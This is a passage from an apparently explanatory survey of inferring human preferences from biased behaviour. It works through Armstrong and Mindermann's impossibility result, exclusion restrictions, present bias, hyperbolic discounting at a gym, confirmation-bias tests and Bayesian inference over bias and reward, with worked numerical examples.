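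Asking her doesn't avoid the problem, because speech is behaviour too. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) extends the point to everything people have written about their own minds. A machine could interpret a psychology textbook as a series of actions by its author, much as a listener interprets a dishonest politician's speech. It could then predict every word without treating any of the book's claims as true.

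Kőszegi and Rabin had reached a related conclusion in economics, that even if people never made mistakes, an unlimited record of their choices would not show which situations make them better off. How someone feels about an outcome may depend on which other options they had. For example, a person who always shares when they have the chance may enjoy sharing, or they may do it only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had given them the chance.

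*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats Armstrong and Mindermann's result as the limit on what behaviour alone can reveal. In *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues prove a similar limit for passively watching users who have one simple kind of bias, but they find that deliberate interventions can expose another kind.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't eliminate the three degenerate explanations, even though all three look contrived.

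They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Take any compatible pair $(D, r)$. A short instruction, "apply $D$ to $r$", turns it into the policy $\pi$. Another short instruction turns $\pi$ into a degenerate pair, for example "give 1 to whatever $\pi$ does, then take the highest reward". So for every compatible pair,

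$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(D, r) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra instructions. The inequality also covers the simplest compatible pair, so the degenerate ones are within $c$ of the minimum. Negating both parts of a pair takes only a short instruction as well, so $(-D, -r)$ is within $c$ of $(D, r)$.

The proof depends on an assumption about the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the person's real planner and reward function, while every other planner-reward pair takes millions of symbols. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the inventor already knew it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the extra instructions are short. This seems fair for ordinary languages, where finding the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.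 But nobody has a general definition of a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave the question of how small $c$ should be to intuition.

Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex wouldn't help either, because a degenerate explanation could use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

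### What they prove and what they conjecture

These proofs show that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be, but not how simple the true one is. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. If $c$ is 20 bits and the true explanation is the simplest of all, it could be up to a million times more probable than the degenerate ones.

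Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong answer also requires the true explanation to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, but their arguments are informal because by "true" they mean the explanation that fits human judgements about rationality, and defining that explanation formally would nearly solve the problem.

They argue that human biases take a lot of describing. In *anchoring*, for example, irrelevant numbers influence people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full description of the planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This makes the true explanation complex, but the degenerate explanations are complex too, because they have to reproduce the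 same purchases. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour might even combine a realistic planner with a realistic reward function, in which case the true explanation would be about as simple as any other.

Their better argument is that the true explanation contains a list of the person's mistakes, which the policy lacks. The list would include paying more because of a social security number, but not paying more for tastier chocolate. The degenerate explanations have trivial lists, since the greedy planner never errs and the anti-greedy planner always does. Unless some short rule can extract the real list from the behaviour, the true explanation must be longer than the degenerate ones by roughly the length of that list.

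People's disagreements are some evidence against such a rule. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people sometimes change their minds when arguing about what is rational in a lottery puzzle. But such a rule could exist and people could apply it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have searched for one for thousands of years without success. That is weaker evidence, because physicists haven't found a complete set of laws either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a poor guide to physics.

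The result about negated pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the true explanation is among the simplest, its negation is nearly as simple, and there is no obvious reason why the true one should be the simpler of the two. "Take the largest" is no shorter than "take the smallest", and describing profit takes about as long as describing loss. All the compatible explanations also make the same predictions forever, so later observations can't rule any of them out, as they might a wrong theory in physics that had survived Occam's razor.

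### People judge one another's wants and mistakes

One objection is that people work out what others want every day, and often agree. Evans and colleagues' participants, for instance, readily recognised when someone had given in to temptation. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* calls it perplexing that people easily tell a fully rational person from a fully anti-rational one, even though the theorem implies that behaviour can't distinguish them.

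A commenter on that post doubted that people can do this. The commenter wouldn't expect to be able to tell a shopkeeper pursuing profit from another who was trying to make a loss but always chose the worst way to do it. The post's author replied that they would refuse to believe the story about the second shopkeeper, because they strongly expect people to pursue what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann likewise think people agree because they share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. Kőszegi and Rabin's analysis of the gambler depends on one such assumption, that a dollar is worth the same to the gambler whichever way the coin lands. They describe this as "painfully reasonable", and it is reasonable, but the gambler's bets don't prove it.

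Perhaps people can identify their own mistakes. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed could reconsider, and many revised their choices to fit the rule. An observer can reasonably treat the revised choice as the better guide to what the person wants, but this is another normative assumption, because the revision is also behaviour.

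Some philosophers and economists reject the assumption. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* considers people whose choices change with details that seem irrelevant to their interests. The paper argues that it is a mistake to attribute these changes to faulty reasoning, and that it isn't obvious which choice, if any, reflects what the person really wants.

Agreement between people also can't reveal an error that they all share. For example, *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on training language models on human judgements, gives each judge a number for how strongly some feature of an answer sways them. Suppose the feature is length and three judges have biases of 1, 2 and 3 points per hundred words. Biases of 0, 1 and 2 would fit their judgements equally well if every hundred words also made an answer 1 point better. The judgements can show which judges are more biased than others,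 but not how biased they are on average.

Armstrong's practical proposal in *Figuring out what Alice wants* is to extract the normative assumptions that people already make and give them to the machine. A commenter objected that these assumptions are just as hard to extract as people's preferences. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think doing this was impossible.

Much depends on how many assumptions a machine would need to tell biases from preferences. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of each are enough for it to start reading psychology books as people do. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are so entangled in the brain that the machine makes mistakes as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples. The gambler's fallacy seems to support the optimistic scenario, because it is a false belief about a coin. Anchoring is harder to tell from a preference,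 since Armstrong considers it formally very close to a taste.

### One planner for every task

The indifferent planner works as an explanation partly because the theorem doesn't limit what a planner can do. Shah and colleagues assume that people plan the same way in similar tasks, which rules out many explanations.

Suppose someone walks down the same street on two evenings and turns left on one and right on the other. A planner that ignores rewards would turn the same way both times, so it no longer fits the behaviour.

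Now suppose the person wants the same things on both evenings, but roadworks on the second make them turn at a corner where they had gone straight on. The greedy planner considers only the immediate reward for each action at the corner. Those rewards haven't changed, so it would go straight on again. (The observer has to know that the person's wants stayed the same, which is already an assumption.)

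| Explanation | Same task, different behaviour | Same wants, different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner | Ruled out | Fits |
| Greedy planner | Fits | Ruled out |
| Anti-greedy planner | Fits | Ruled out |
| Real planner and real rewards, both negated | Fits | Fits |

The last row survives both tests. If the person's behaviour in each task $w_k$ is $\pi_k = D(w_k, r_k)$, define a new planner by $D'(w, r) = D(w, -r)$. Then

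$$D'(w_k, -r_k) = D(w_k, r_k) = \pi_k$$

in every task. $D'$ is a single planner, and it is almost as simple as $D$. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who watched a perfect planner could therefore conclude that the person was doing as badly as possible, and that a machine acting on the inferred rewards would do the worst thing available.

Negation is one of many such relabellings. For example, an observer could swap the rewards for snacks and meals in every task and assume a planner that swaps them back. A preference for simple planners would exclude the more elaborate relabellings but not negation, which is about as simple as a relabelling can be.

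Considering only sensible planners rules out one that always does its worst, but it still leaves room for a lot of error. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' version of the problem, in which people plan perfectly but the observer doesn't know how much they discount the future or what they think their actions will lead to. Even with perfect planning, behaviour doesn't determine people's discounting, beliefs and rewards without further restrictions.

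If people use separate heuristics for separate kinds of task, the full ambiguity returns. Each kind of task then has its own planner $D_k$, so the observer can choose any reward function for it and assume that $D_k$ returns the observed policy $\pi_k$ whatever the reward.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when one planner has settings that vary. The person who chooses a snack worth 2 over a distant meal four evenings in five gives the meal some fraction $\theta$ of its real value $m$. With $\beta = 1$ as before, the choices imply

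$$m = \frac{2 - \ln 4}{\theta} \approx \frac{0.61}{\theta}$$

At any $\theta$ below about 0.31, the meal is worth more than the snack. Suppose the observer watches ten choices like this, each between a nearby option of known value and a distant one of unknown value. If $\theta$ is the same throughout, there are ten equations and eleven unknowns, so an observer who learns the real value of one distant option can work out the other nine. If $\theta$ changes from choice to choice, there are twenty unknowns, and learning one value reveals nothing about the other nine.

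### Why a better predictor is not enough

Before Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar practical argument. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find, with these, any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considered it wide open, even for simple decisions in a toy world.

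A perfect model of someone's behaviour only lets a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, it also needs a model of human error that identifies which parts of the behaviour to discard as mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair". Making predictions more accurate, which is how engineers normally improve a model, doesn't help here, because a correct prediction of a mistake looks just like a correct prediction of anything else.

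For example, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner while also inferring the rewards, using the behaviour of a simulated perfect planner on small grids with walls. One version of the network had already learned to plan well, and the other started with no training. They then tested how well each version predicted behaviour after the walls had moved, and how much reward a machine could earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

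| Starting point | Actions predicted correctly | Share of the possible reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Network that already plans well | 64% | 88.5% |
| Untrained network | 72% | 2.6% |

The untrained network became the better predictor, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. It seems to have found a planner and rewards that worked well together, although the rewards were of little use with any other planner.

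Christiano doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. Progress in cognitive science might even show that the question has no well-defined answer. But Christiano thinks the approach works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Designing a city probably isn't such a domain.

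## What extra assumptions or data make a bias identifiable?

Two corridors, each five steps long, lead off a hall. The left one has an apple at its first step and the right one has a pear at its fourth. A visitor may walk to the end of one corridor and keep the fruit they find. They go left and get the apple. The two fruits then swap places, and the visitor goes left again and gets the pear.

A perfect planner who cares only about the fruit would choose apples once and pears once only if they liked both equally. A short-sighted visitor who looks only two steps ahead would make these choices because they see only one fruit each time and take it. The effort of walking doesn't explain the choices, because both corridors are the same length.

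Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't support such a conclusion, so the example also assumes that the visitor wants the same things on both occasions, plans in the same way, and cares about nothing but the fruit. The last assumption is less safe than it looks, because swapping the fruits leaves the nearer one on the left, and a visitor who likes the left-hand corridor would make the same choices. The observer can test for that preference by moving the nearer fruit to the right.

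The observer now knows that the visitor is short-sighted, but not which fruit they prefer. Putting both fruits at the first step would show their preference. Finding out why the visitor is short-sighted would take another test. Someone who looks only two steps ahead ignores a distant apple however good it is, while someone who discounts steeply ignores it unless it is good enough. If the apple is worth twice as much as the pear, a visitor who discounts by more than about 21% per step takes the nearby pear, but a large enough pile of apples at the far end would change their mind.

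### Layouts that trigger different heuristics

The inference fails if the visitor may use a different heuristic for each layout.

| Visitor | Apple near, pear far | Pear near, apple far |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers apples, always plans perfectly | Apple | Apple |
| Prefers pears, always plans perfectly | Pear | Pear |
| Prefers either, always looks two steps ahead | Apple | Pear |
| Prefers apples, but grabs the nearest fruit when it is a pear | Apple | Pear |
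| Prefers pears, but grabs the nearest fruit when it is an apple | Apple | Pear |

With separate heuristics, the observer can conclude only that the visitor failed to plan perfectly at least once. They can't tell when, so they don't know which choice reflects the visitor's taste.

How serious this is depends on what triggers a heuristic. If people choose a heuristic by features they can see at a glance, such as the number of prizes and the distance to each, the visitor will use the same one both times, because the swap changes neither, and the inference still holds. It fails if the fruit itself is the trigger, as it would be for someone who thinks calmly about apples but grabs any pear within reach. Swapping the prizes is a good test because it changes so little, and it is much better than comparing the visitor's choices in a corridor with their choices in a supermarket.

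### Changing the future but not the present

Economists use the term *exclusion restriction* for the assumption that some circumstance affects a person's future rewards but not their present ones. For example, adding apples at the far end of a corridor changes what the visitor can get later but not the immediate reward of the first step. If such a circumstance changes what the person does now, the change must come from the weight they give to the future.

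*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) collects examples from applied economics of variables that affect future payoffs but not current ones. News about next year's games changes the future value of a games console but doesn't make it more fun today. A rule that will raise the cost of an old machine later doesn't change this year's costs. The price at which a student expects to resell a textbook doesn't affect how useful the book is during the course.

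Suppose that console owners decide next year whether to buy one new game, and that 90% buy it if it is good and 50% if it is poor. In the economists' model, where every option gets a random shock, the value of being able to choose is $-\ln$ of the probability of buying nothing, if buying nothing is worth 0. Owning a console next year is therefore worth $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ if the game is good and $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69$ if it is poor. Not owning one is worth 0, because there is nothing to choose.

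This year, 60% of shoppers buy the console after good news about the game and 40% after bad news. Their choices follow

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{buy})}{P(\text{don't buy})} = r + \gamma V$$

where $r$ is what the console is worth this year, after its price, and $V$ is what it will be worth next year. The left-hand side is 0.41 after good news and −0.41 after bad news. Since $r$ is the same in both cases, subtracting removes it, which leaves $0.81 = \gamma \times 1.61$. So $\gamma$ is about 0.50, and $r$ is about −0.75. The shoppers are paying now for fun that they expect next year, and the observer has inferred both how patient they are and what they want.

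The calculation goes wrong if the restriction is false. If good news also makes the console fashionable to own today, it raises $r$ as well as $V$, and the observer mistakes the effect of fashion for patience. The observer can sometimes detect such a problem from the data. If good news had moved the left-hand side by 2, $\gamma$ would have been 1.24, implying that shoppers care more about next year than about this one. Without an exclusion restriction, the observer would get no such warning, because the model can fit any pattern of choices with any discount factor.

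In longer problems, the value of the future also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, and the equation can have several solutions. Abbring and Daljord prove that it has finitely many if we exclude discount factors close to 1, and only one in problems about when to stop or replace something.

This method compares two situations within one kind of task, so people can plan differently in other kinds. Abbring and Daljord recommend estimating discount factors in the setting where they will be used, because past estimates vary substantially between settings. But the method assumes that people use the same heuristic after good and bad news. If good news makes shoppers think a year ahead and bad news doesn't, no single $\gamma$ describes them.

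### Two restrictions for present bias

In the quasi-hyperbolic model of present bias, the observer must estimate two numbers: the penalty $b$ on everything that isn't immediate and the ordinary discount factor $\delta$. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) show in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

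To see why, suppose an action today brings fixed rewards tomorrow and the day after. Raising tomorrow's reward by 1 shifts the log-odds of the action by $b\delta$, and raising the next day's reward by 1 shifts them by $b\delta^2$. If the shifts are 0.63 and 0.567, then $\delta = 0.567/0.63 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.63/0.9 = 0.7$. An observer who could change only tomorrow's reward would learn that $b\delta = 0.63$, which also fits a person with no present bias and $\delta = 0.63$. For the same reason, data from only two periods cannot separate $b$ from $\delta$, however many restrictions the observer has.

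Usually what happens tomorrow depends on what the person chooses tomorrow, and a present-biased person disagrees with their future self about that. Abbring and colleagues assume a sophisticated person, who correctly predicts these later choices. Each restriction then becomes a polynomial equation in $b$ and $\delta$, and the observer can calculate its coefficients from how often people take each action. With $T$ periods and restrictions that apply in periods $t_a$ and $t_b$, the two equations have at most

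$$(T - t_a)(T - t_b)$$

solutions, apart from special cases in which they overlap. For ten periods and restrictions in the first two, that is 72. If the task has no fixed end and $J$ possible situations, the limit is $J^2$. There may be far fewer solutions, or none, in which case the model is wrong. Further restrictions can also eliminate some of them. But each remaining pair of $b$ and $\delta$ comes with its own reward function, so two remaining pairs give two accounts of what the person wants.

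Even a unique solution can be hard to find in practice. Abbring and colleagues ran 100 simulations of choices by a million people with $b = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.5$. The estimates were spread along the curve $b\delta = 0.4$, so they recovered the product well but not $b$ and $\delta$ separately. A model without present bias, fitted to such data, gave a discount factor of 0.40, which misrepresents people who give in to temptation as people who care very little about the future.

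Abbring and colleagues also applied the method to margarine purchases. They assume that a rival brand's price doesn't change how much a shopper enjoys brand A today. The rival's price does help predict next month's prices, which matter to a shopper who expects to get used to brand A and stick with it. The estimates of present bias are not public because the data are proprietary. An earlier study of the same purchases, whose model left out present bias, estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41. At that rate, a reward four weeks away counts for less than 3% of its value. Hardly anyone who discounted everything so steeply would save money or finish a degree, so the figure probably describes little beyond how people buy margarine.

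Because the estimates are so imprecise, Abbring and colleagues suggest looking more directly for changes of mind like the one over the 100 and 110 dollars. But a person without the bias might also change their mind if they needed cash that day. Better evidence might come from people who restrict their own future options and get nothing for it at the time, for example by locking away savings. A perfect planner has no reason to do that, but neither does a naive person, who doesn't expect to give in. This evidence would therefore reveal the bias in Beth, who walked the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop, but not in Alice, who went in.

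### When the bias is known but the wants are not

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that knowing exactly how a person discounts is not enough to work out what the person would do without the bias.

Their example is a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits, one step later, have a reward of 30. Going home has a reward of 0 at any point. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining seems worthwhile. Once they have joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person joins and doesn't exercise, and a sophisticated one doesn't join. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who joins and sticks to the original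 plan.

Another person discounts in the same way as the naive person, but likes owning a membership, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it.

| | Reward for joining | Reward for exercising | Later benefits | Advantage of joining | Advantage of exercising after joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 |
| Likes owning a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

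The noisy version of the planner depends only on the two advantages. With a noise parameter of 1, both people join 73% of the time and then go home 73% of the time, so no number of visits would tell them apart. But they need different help. Without discounting, the person who gives in to temptation would gain 14 by exercising after joining, while the person who likes owning a membership would lose 1.

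This is a version of potential shaping. In each state, the observer can add the same amount to the value of every action without changing the behaviour, and some reward function produces each such change. Shaping doesn't alter which plan is best for an ordinary discounter, but for a hyperbolic discounter, a change in rewards that leaves the biased behaviour the same can alter what that person would do under a different discount function. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens, whatever the true rewards, in every task of limited length where actions have some influence on what comes next, if the two discount functions weight the next step differently relative to the present.

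An exclusion restriction would help here. Suppose both people learn that exercise at this gym does no good. The advantage of exercising falls from −1 to −16 for the person who gives in to temptation, but does not change for the other. The observer has to assume that the news changes only the benefits of exercise and not how unpleasant it feels.

Using a separate heuristic for each task would make inference even harder. The proof assumes the observer already knows the correct planner, but here the observer would also have to learn how the person discounts at the gym, at work and at home.

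### Making an option fail on purpose

An observer who can change a person's circumstances doesn't have to wait for a convenient piece of news. Biechy and colleagues study when this ability makes a difference, using a simple model of a user who learns from experience. The user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success that the user doesn't know. For each option, the user draws a success rate at random from the range they consider plausible, then takes the option with the highest draw. Afterwards they update their beliefs by the correct rule. The bias lies in how they perceive the results, and the observer sees only their choices.

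One kind of bias is a fixed distortion. The user perceives a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. If an option really succeeds with probability $\mu$, it seems to succeed with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

Biechy and colleagues prove that this user makes every sequence of choices with the same probability as an unbiased user whose options really succeed at the rates $\nu$. This holds because the user learns only from perceived results. For example, with $u = 0.75$ and $v = 0.15$, options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An observer who doesn't know the true rates can only guess whether the user is biased.

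In this example the best option still looks best, as it does whenever $u$ is greater than $v$, so the bias does limited harm. But with $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.8$, an option that succeeds 20% of the time seems to succeed 70% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time seems to succeed 50% of the time. The user would come to favour the worse option, and an observer would mistake it for the better one. One remedy is to record the results as well as the choices. In the simulations, an observer who saw both could tell biased users from unbiased ones.

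The other bias is *confirmation bias*, which here means that the more users already trust an option, the more they explain away its failures. Under certain conditions on their initial beliefs, users have some chance of sticking with a worse option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

An observer can expose this bias by deliberately making an option fail many times in a row. Suppose a user expects the option to succeed five times in six, and the observer makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user now expects it to succeed about 23% of the time and switches to another option. A user who perceived every failure as a success expects about 95% and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, for any error rate the observer will accept, a long enough run of failures lets the observer detect the bias from the user's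 next choice with at most that error. This requires that the user be confident enough in the option beforehand and that the bias be strong enough near certainty. In their main example, the proof guaranteed detection after 260 failures, but 16 clearly separated biased from unbiased users in simulations. When the observer had to wait for the user to choose the option instead of forcing the choice, it took 27 rounds.

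These users were extremely biased. Under the simulation's formula, someone who expects success five times in six recognises only about one failure in 3,600. Weaker biases were harder to detect. The test can also miss a fixed distortion. A user who overlooks a quarter of successes but never imagines one ($v = 0$) perceives forced failures correctly, as an unbiased user does. A run of forced successes should expose this user, who would miss some of them, but Biechy and colleagues consider only forced failures. They leave open which interventions would reveal a fixed distortion with $v$ above 0, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

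A more basic difficulty for inferring wants is that the model assumes the user wants successes. A person who loves a hopeless football team will also keep supporting it after 16 defeats, without misperceiving any of them. The test can tell a biased learner from an unbiased one, but it can't tell either from someone who likes the option for its own sake. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that habits, changing goals and other motives could explain real choices, and that their guarantees hold only within the assumed model. They also say that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, that nobody should fabricate outcomes, and that safe tests require low stakes and people's consent.

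The test covers one domain at a time. It could show that someone explains away a favourite restaurant's failures without revealing anything about how they judge their investments. Even within a domain, it works only if the user keeps learning in the same way throughout the run, and a long series of failures is the kind of event that might make them switch to another heuristic.

### Choosing a task that brings out the difference

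An observer can also learn more by choosing the task carefully before collecting any data. *Bayesian experimental design* does this by calculating how much each possible task would be expected to reduce the observer's uncertainty. If $\theta$ is the unknown feature of the planner and $\xi$ is the task, the *expected information gain* is

$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = H(\theta) - E[\,H(\theta \mid \text{data}, \xi)\,]$$

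where $H$ measures uncertainty and the expectation is over the behaviour that the task might produce.

Suppose the observer knows that the visitor in the corridors prefers apples, and thinks the visitor is equally likely to be short-sighted or far-sighted. With the apple nearby, both kinds of visitor take it, and the observer learns nothing. With the pear nearby, the short-sighted visitor takes the pear and the far-sighted one takes the apple, so the observer learns which kind the visitor is, a gain of one bit. If visitors make the wrong choice 10% of the time, the gain falls to 0.53 bits, and the observer would want to see several choices.

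In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a planning task like the one with the spider, in which people click to reveal gains and losses before choosing a path. They simulated people who look one, two or three steps ahead and remember only the last two values they revealed. The table shows how often they identified the right planning depth by exact calculation when each place led to two others. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

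| Depth of the task | Planning depth identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 6 | 72% |

The shallowest task was useless for inferring how far ahead people plan, presumably because it ends before a long-range planner can do anything different from a short-range one. Collecting more data from this task would not help.

Dubey and colleagues conclude that no one task is best for every purpose, partly because the shallowest task always identified people who looked one step ahead and remembered two values. That success is probably an accident. When the simulation varied memory as well, this task identified the right one of six types 17% of the time, no better than chance. A method that gave the same answer for everyone would score 100% on one type and 0% on the other five. The other differences between tasks are more convincing. For example, a task of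 depth 3 often provided the most information per click, which matters when participants get tired.

The method depends heavily on the planner staying the same from task to task. Real people seem to look further ahead when a puzzle requires it, so a task that requires deep planning may produce the depth that the observer measures. Dubey and colleagues' simulated people had a fixed planning depth, and the observer knew what they wanted. If heuristics differ by domain, the method can still find the most informative task within a domain, but the result may not hold outside it. The observer could instead include the possibility of several heuristics in $\theta$ and look for tasks that distinguish them.

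### Watching someone who is still learning

Some errors disappear with practice. A person who has just joined a film service may try every genre before learning that they like thrillers, and an observer who treated the early choices as considered ones would misjudge the person's tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that what an observer can infer from such a record depends on how the learning ends.

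One possible assumption is that the person is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's. But the observer may never learn anything else. A person who always watches thrillers may dislike every other genre or may like all genres equally, and both explanations fit the record perfectly.

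A learner may instead end up noisily rational. They keep making mistakes, and so reveal more about their tastes than someone who learns to choose perfectly. If the person settles into watching thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and horror 10%, then with a noise parameter of 1 a thriller is worth $\ln 3.5 \approx 1.25$ more than a comedy, and a comedy is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ more than a horror film. An observer who knows this can recommend a comedy when there are no thrillers left. As long as the learner's own errors shrink quickly enough, counting choices is enough to estimate all the rewards up to a constant, with an average error that goes to zero.

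These results require no description of how the person learns, so they hold even if people learn about films and restaurants by completely different methods. The observer only needs separate records for the two domains. However, the results depend on a strong assumption that people's lasting habits reflect what they want. A user with confirmation bias may never stop choosing the worse option, and a present-biased person may keep joining gyms for years. An observer who relies on this assumption will reach the wrong conclusion about what such people want, even with a long record of their choices.

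### Limiting the size of errors without describing them

An observer may not know how people go wrong but still have some idea of how badly. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the observer starts with a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and discards every reward function under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit.

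For example, suppose two people with the same tastes choose between tea and coffee, and each loses at most 0.1 per choice on average by not always taking the better drink. The first person takes tea 80% of the time. If tea were better by more than 0.5, this person would lose more than 0.1 on average by taking coffee 20% of the time. If coffee were better by more than 0.125, they would lose more than 0.1 on average by taking tea 80% of the time. The second person takes each drink half the time, so neither drink can be better by more than 0.2. Together, these limits mean that tea is at most 0.2 better than coffee and at most 0.125 worse.

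Each additional person can narrow the range but never widen it. The paper proves that if the demonstrators' mistakes are varied enough and their limits are tight, the observer can recover reward functions under which the truly best behaviour is optimal, even if nobody comes close to behaving that way. The method does not require two people, or one person on two occasions, to use the same heuristic. It requires only that they want the same things and that the limit for each is correct.

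However, setting these limits requires some prior knowledge of the rewards. To say that a tea drinker loses at most 0.1 per choice, someone must already know roughly how much better one drink is than the other. The method discards the true reward function if the limit is too strict, and accepts almost any reward function if it is too generous. A reward function that values everything equally always fits, because under it no choice loses any reward. The observer therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the reward functions that remain.

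## How is a known bias built into the inference?

An observer who knows how people go wrong can build the error into the planner, as Shah and colleagues suggest for the student who missed the deadline. Usually, though, the observer knows only what kind of error to expect. A particular person may show it strongly, weakly or not at all, so the observer has to infer the strength of the bias together with what the person wants.

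The choice between a nearby snack worth 2 and a distant meal is small enough to work through by hand. The observer first writes down a simulated person with the bias as an adjustable number. Here that number is $\theta$, the fraction of the meal's value $m$ that the person counts at the moment of choosing. With a noise parameter of 1,

$$P(\text{snack}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2 - \theta m)}}$$

Setting $\theta = 1$ switches the bias off, so the unbiased person is one of the possibilities.

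The observer next needs a prior over wants and bias together. Suppose the meal is worth 1 or 3, $\theta$ is 1 or ¼, and the observer considers all four combinations equally likely. The person then takes the snack on four evenings out of five. If the chance of a snack on any evening is $p$ under a given combination, the likelihood of this record under that combination is $p^4(1-p)$. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the *joint posterior*, the probability of each combination of wants and bias given the behaviour.

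| Value of the meal | Fraction counted | Chance of a snack | Likelihood of the record | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.077 | 32% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 0.004 | 2% |
| 1 | ¼ | 85% | 0.078 | 33% |
| 3 | ¼ | 78% | 0.081 | 34% |

Adding the rows where the meal is worth 3 gives a 35% chance that the person prefers the meal. An observer who had ruled out the bias would put it at 5%. If the person then takes the meal on an evening when both places are next door, that chance rises from 35% to 60%, because $\theta$ doesn't affect that choice.

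The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. If the observer had started with only a 10% chance of bias, the probability that the person prefers the meal would be 13% after the five evenings. More evenings of the same kind wouldn't remove this dependence, because every pair with $\theta m \approx 0.61$ predicts four snacks in five.

### Doughnuts, a café and a closed noodle shop

Evans and colleagues follow the same steps for Alice and Beth, the two people looking for somewhere to eat. Their simulated person discounts hyperbolically and acts according to

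$$P(a \mid s, d) \propto e^{\beta\, EU_d(s,a)}, \qquad EU_d(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1+kd} + E\big[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\big]$$

where $d$ is how many steps ahead the person is imagining the action. The average runs over what might happen next and what the person expects to do then, which is where naive and sophisticated planners differ. Each restaurant has one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant now and regrettable afterwards.

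Each simulated person is defined by rewards, beliefs about which places are open, a noise level $\beta$, a discount steepness $k$, and a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). Each of these has a uniform prior over a limited range. Because the town is a small grid, a computer can try every combination from a list of possible values. Evans and colleagues wrote the simulated person as a short program in a language that runs the inference automatically, so adding another bias requires changing only the program.

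Alice sets off for the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. With the made-up distances used earlier and doughnuts worth 10, the café's value $V$ has to be high enough for her to set off towards it and low enough for her to give in at the shop door. Without noise, this means

$$\frac{10(1+6k)}{1+3k} < V < 10(1+2k)$$

| Discount steepness $k$ | Values of the café that fit Alice's route |
|---|---|
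| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 16 to 20 |
| 1 | 17.5 to 30 |
| 2 | 18.6 to 50 |

Whatever her $k$, Alice values the café more than the doughnuts she ate. Evans and colleagues' full model, which includes noise, similarly implies that either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café more than doughnuts, but not too much more.

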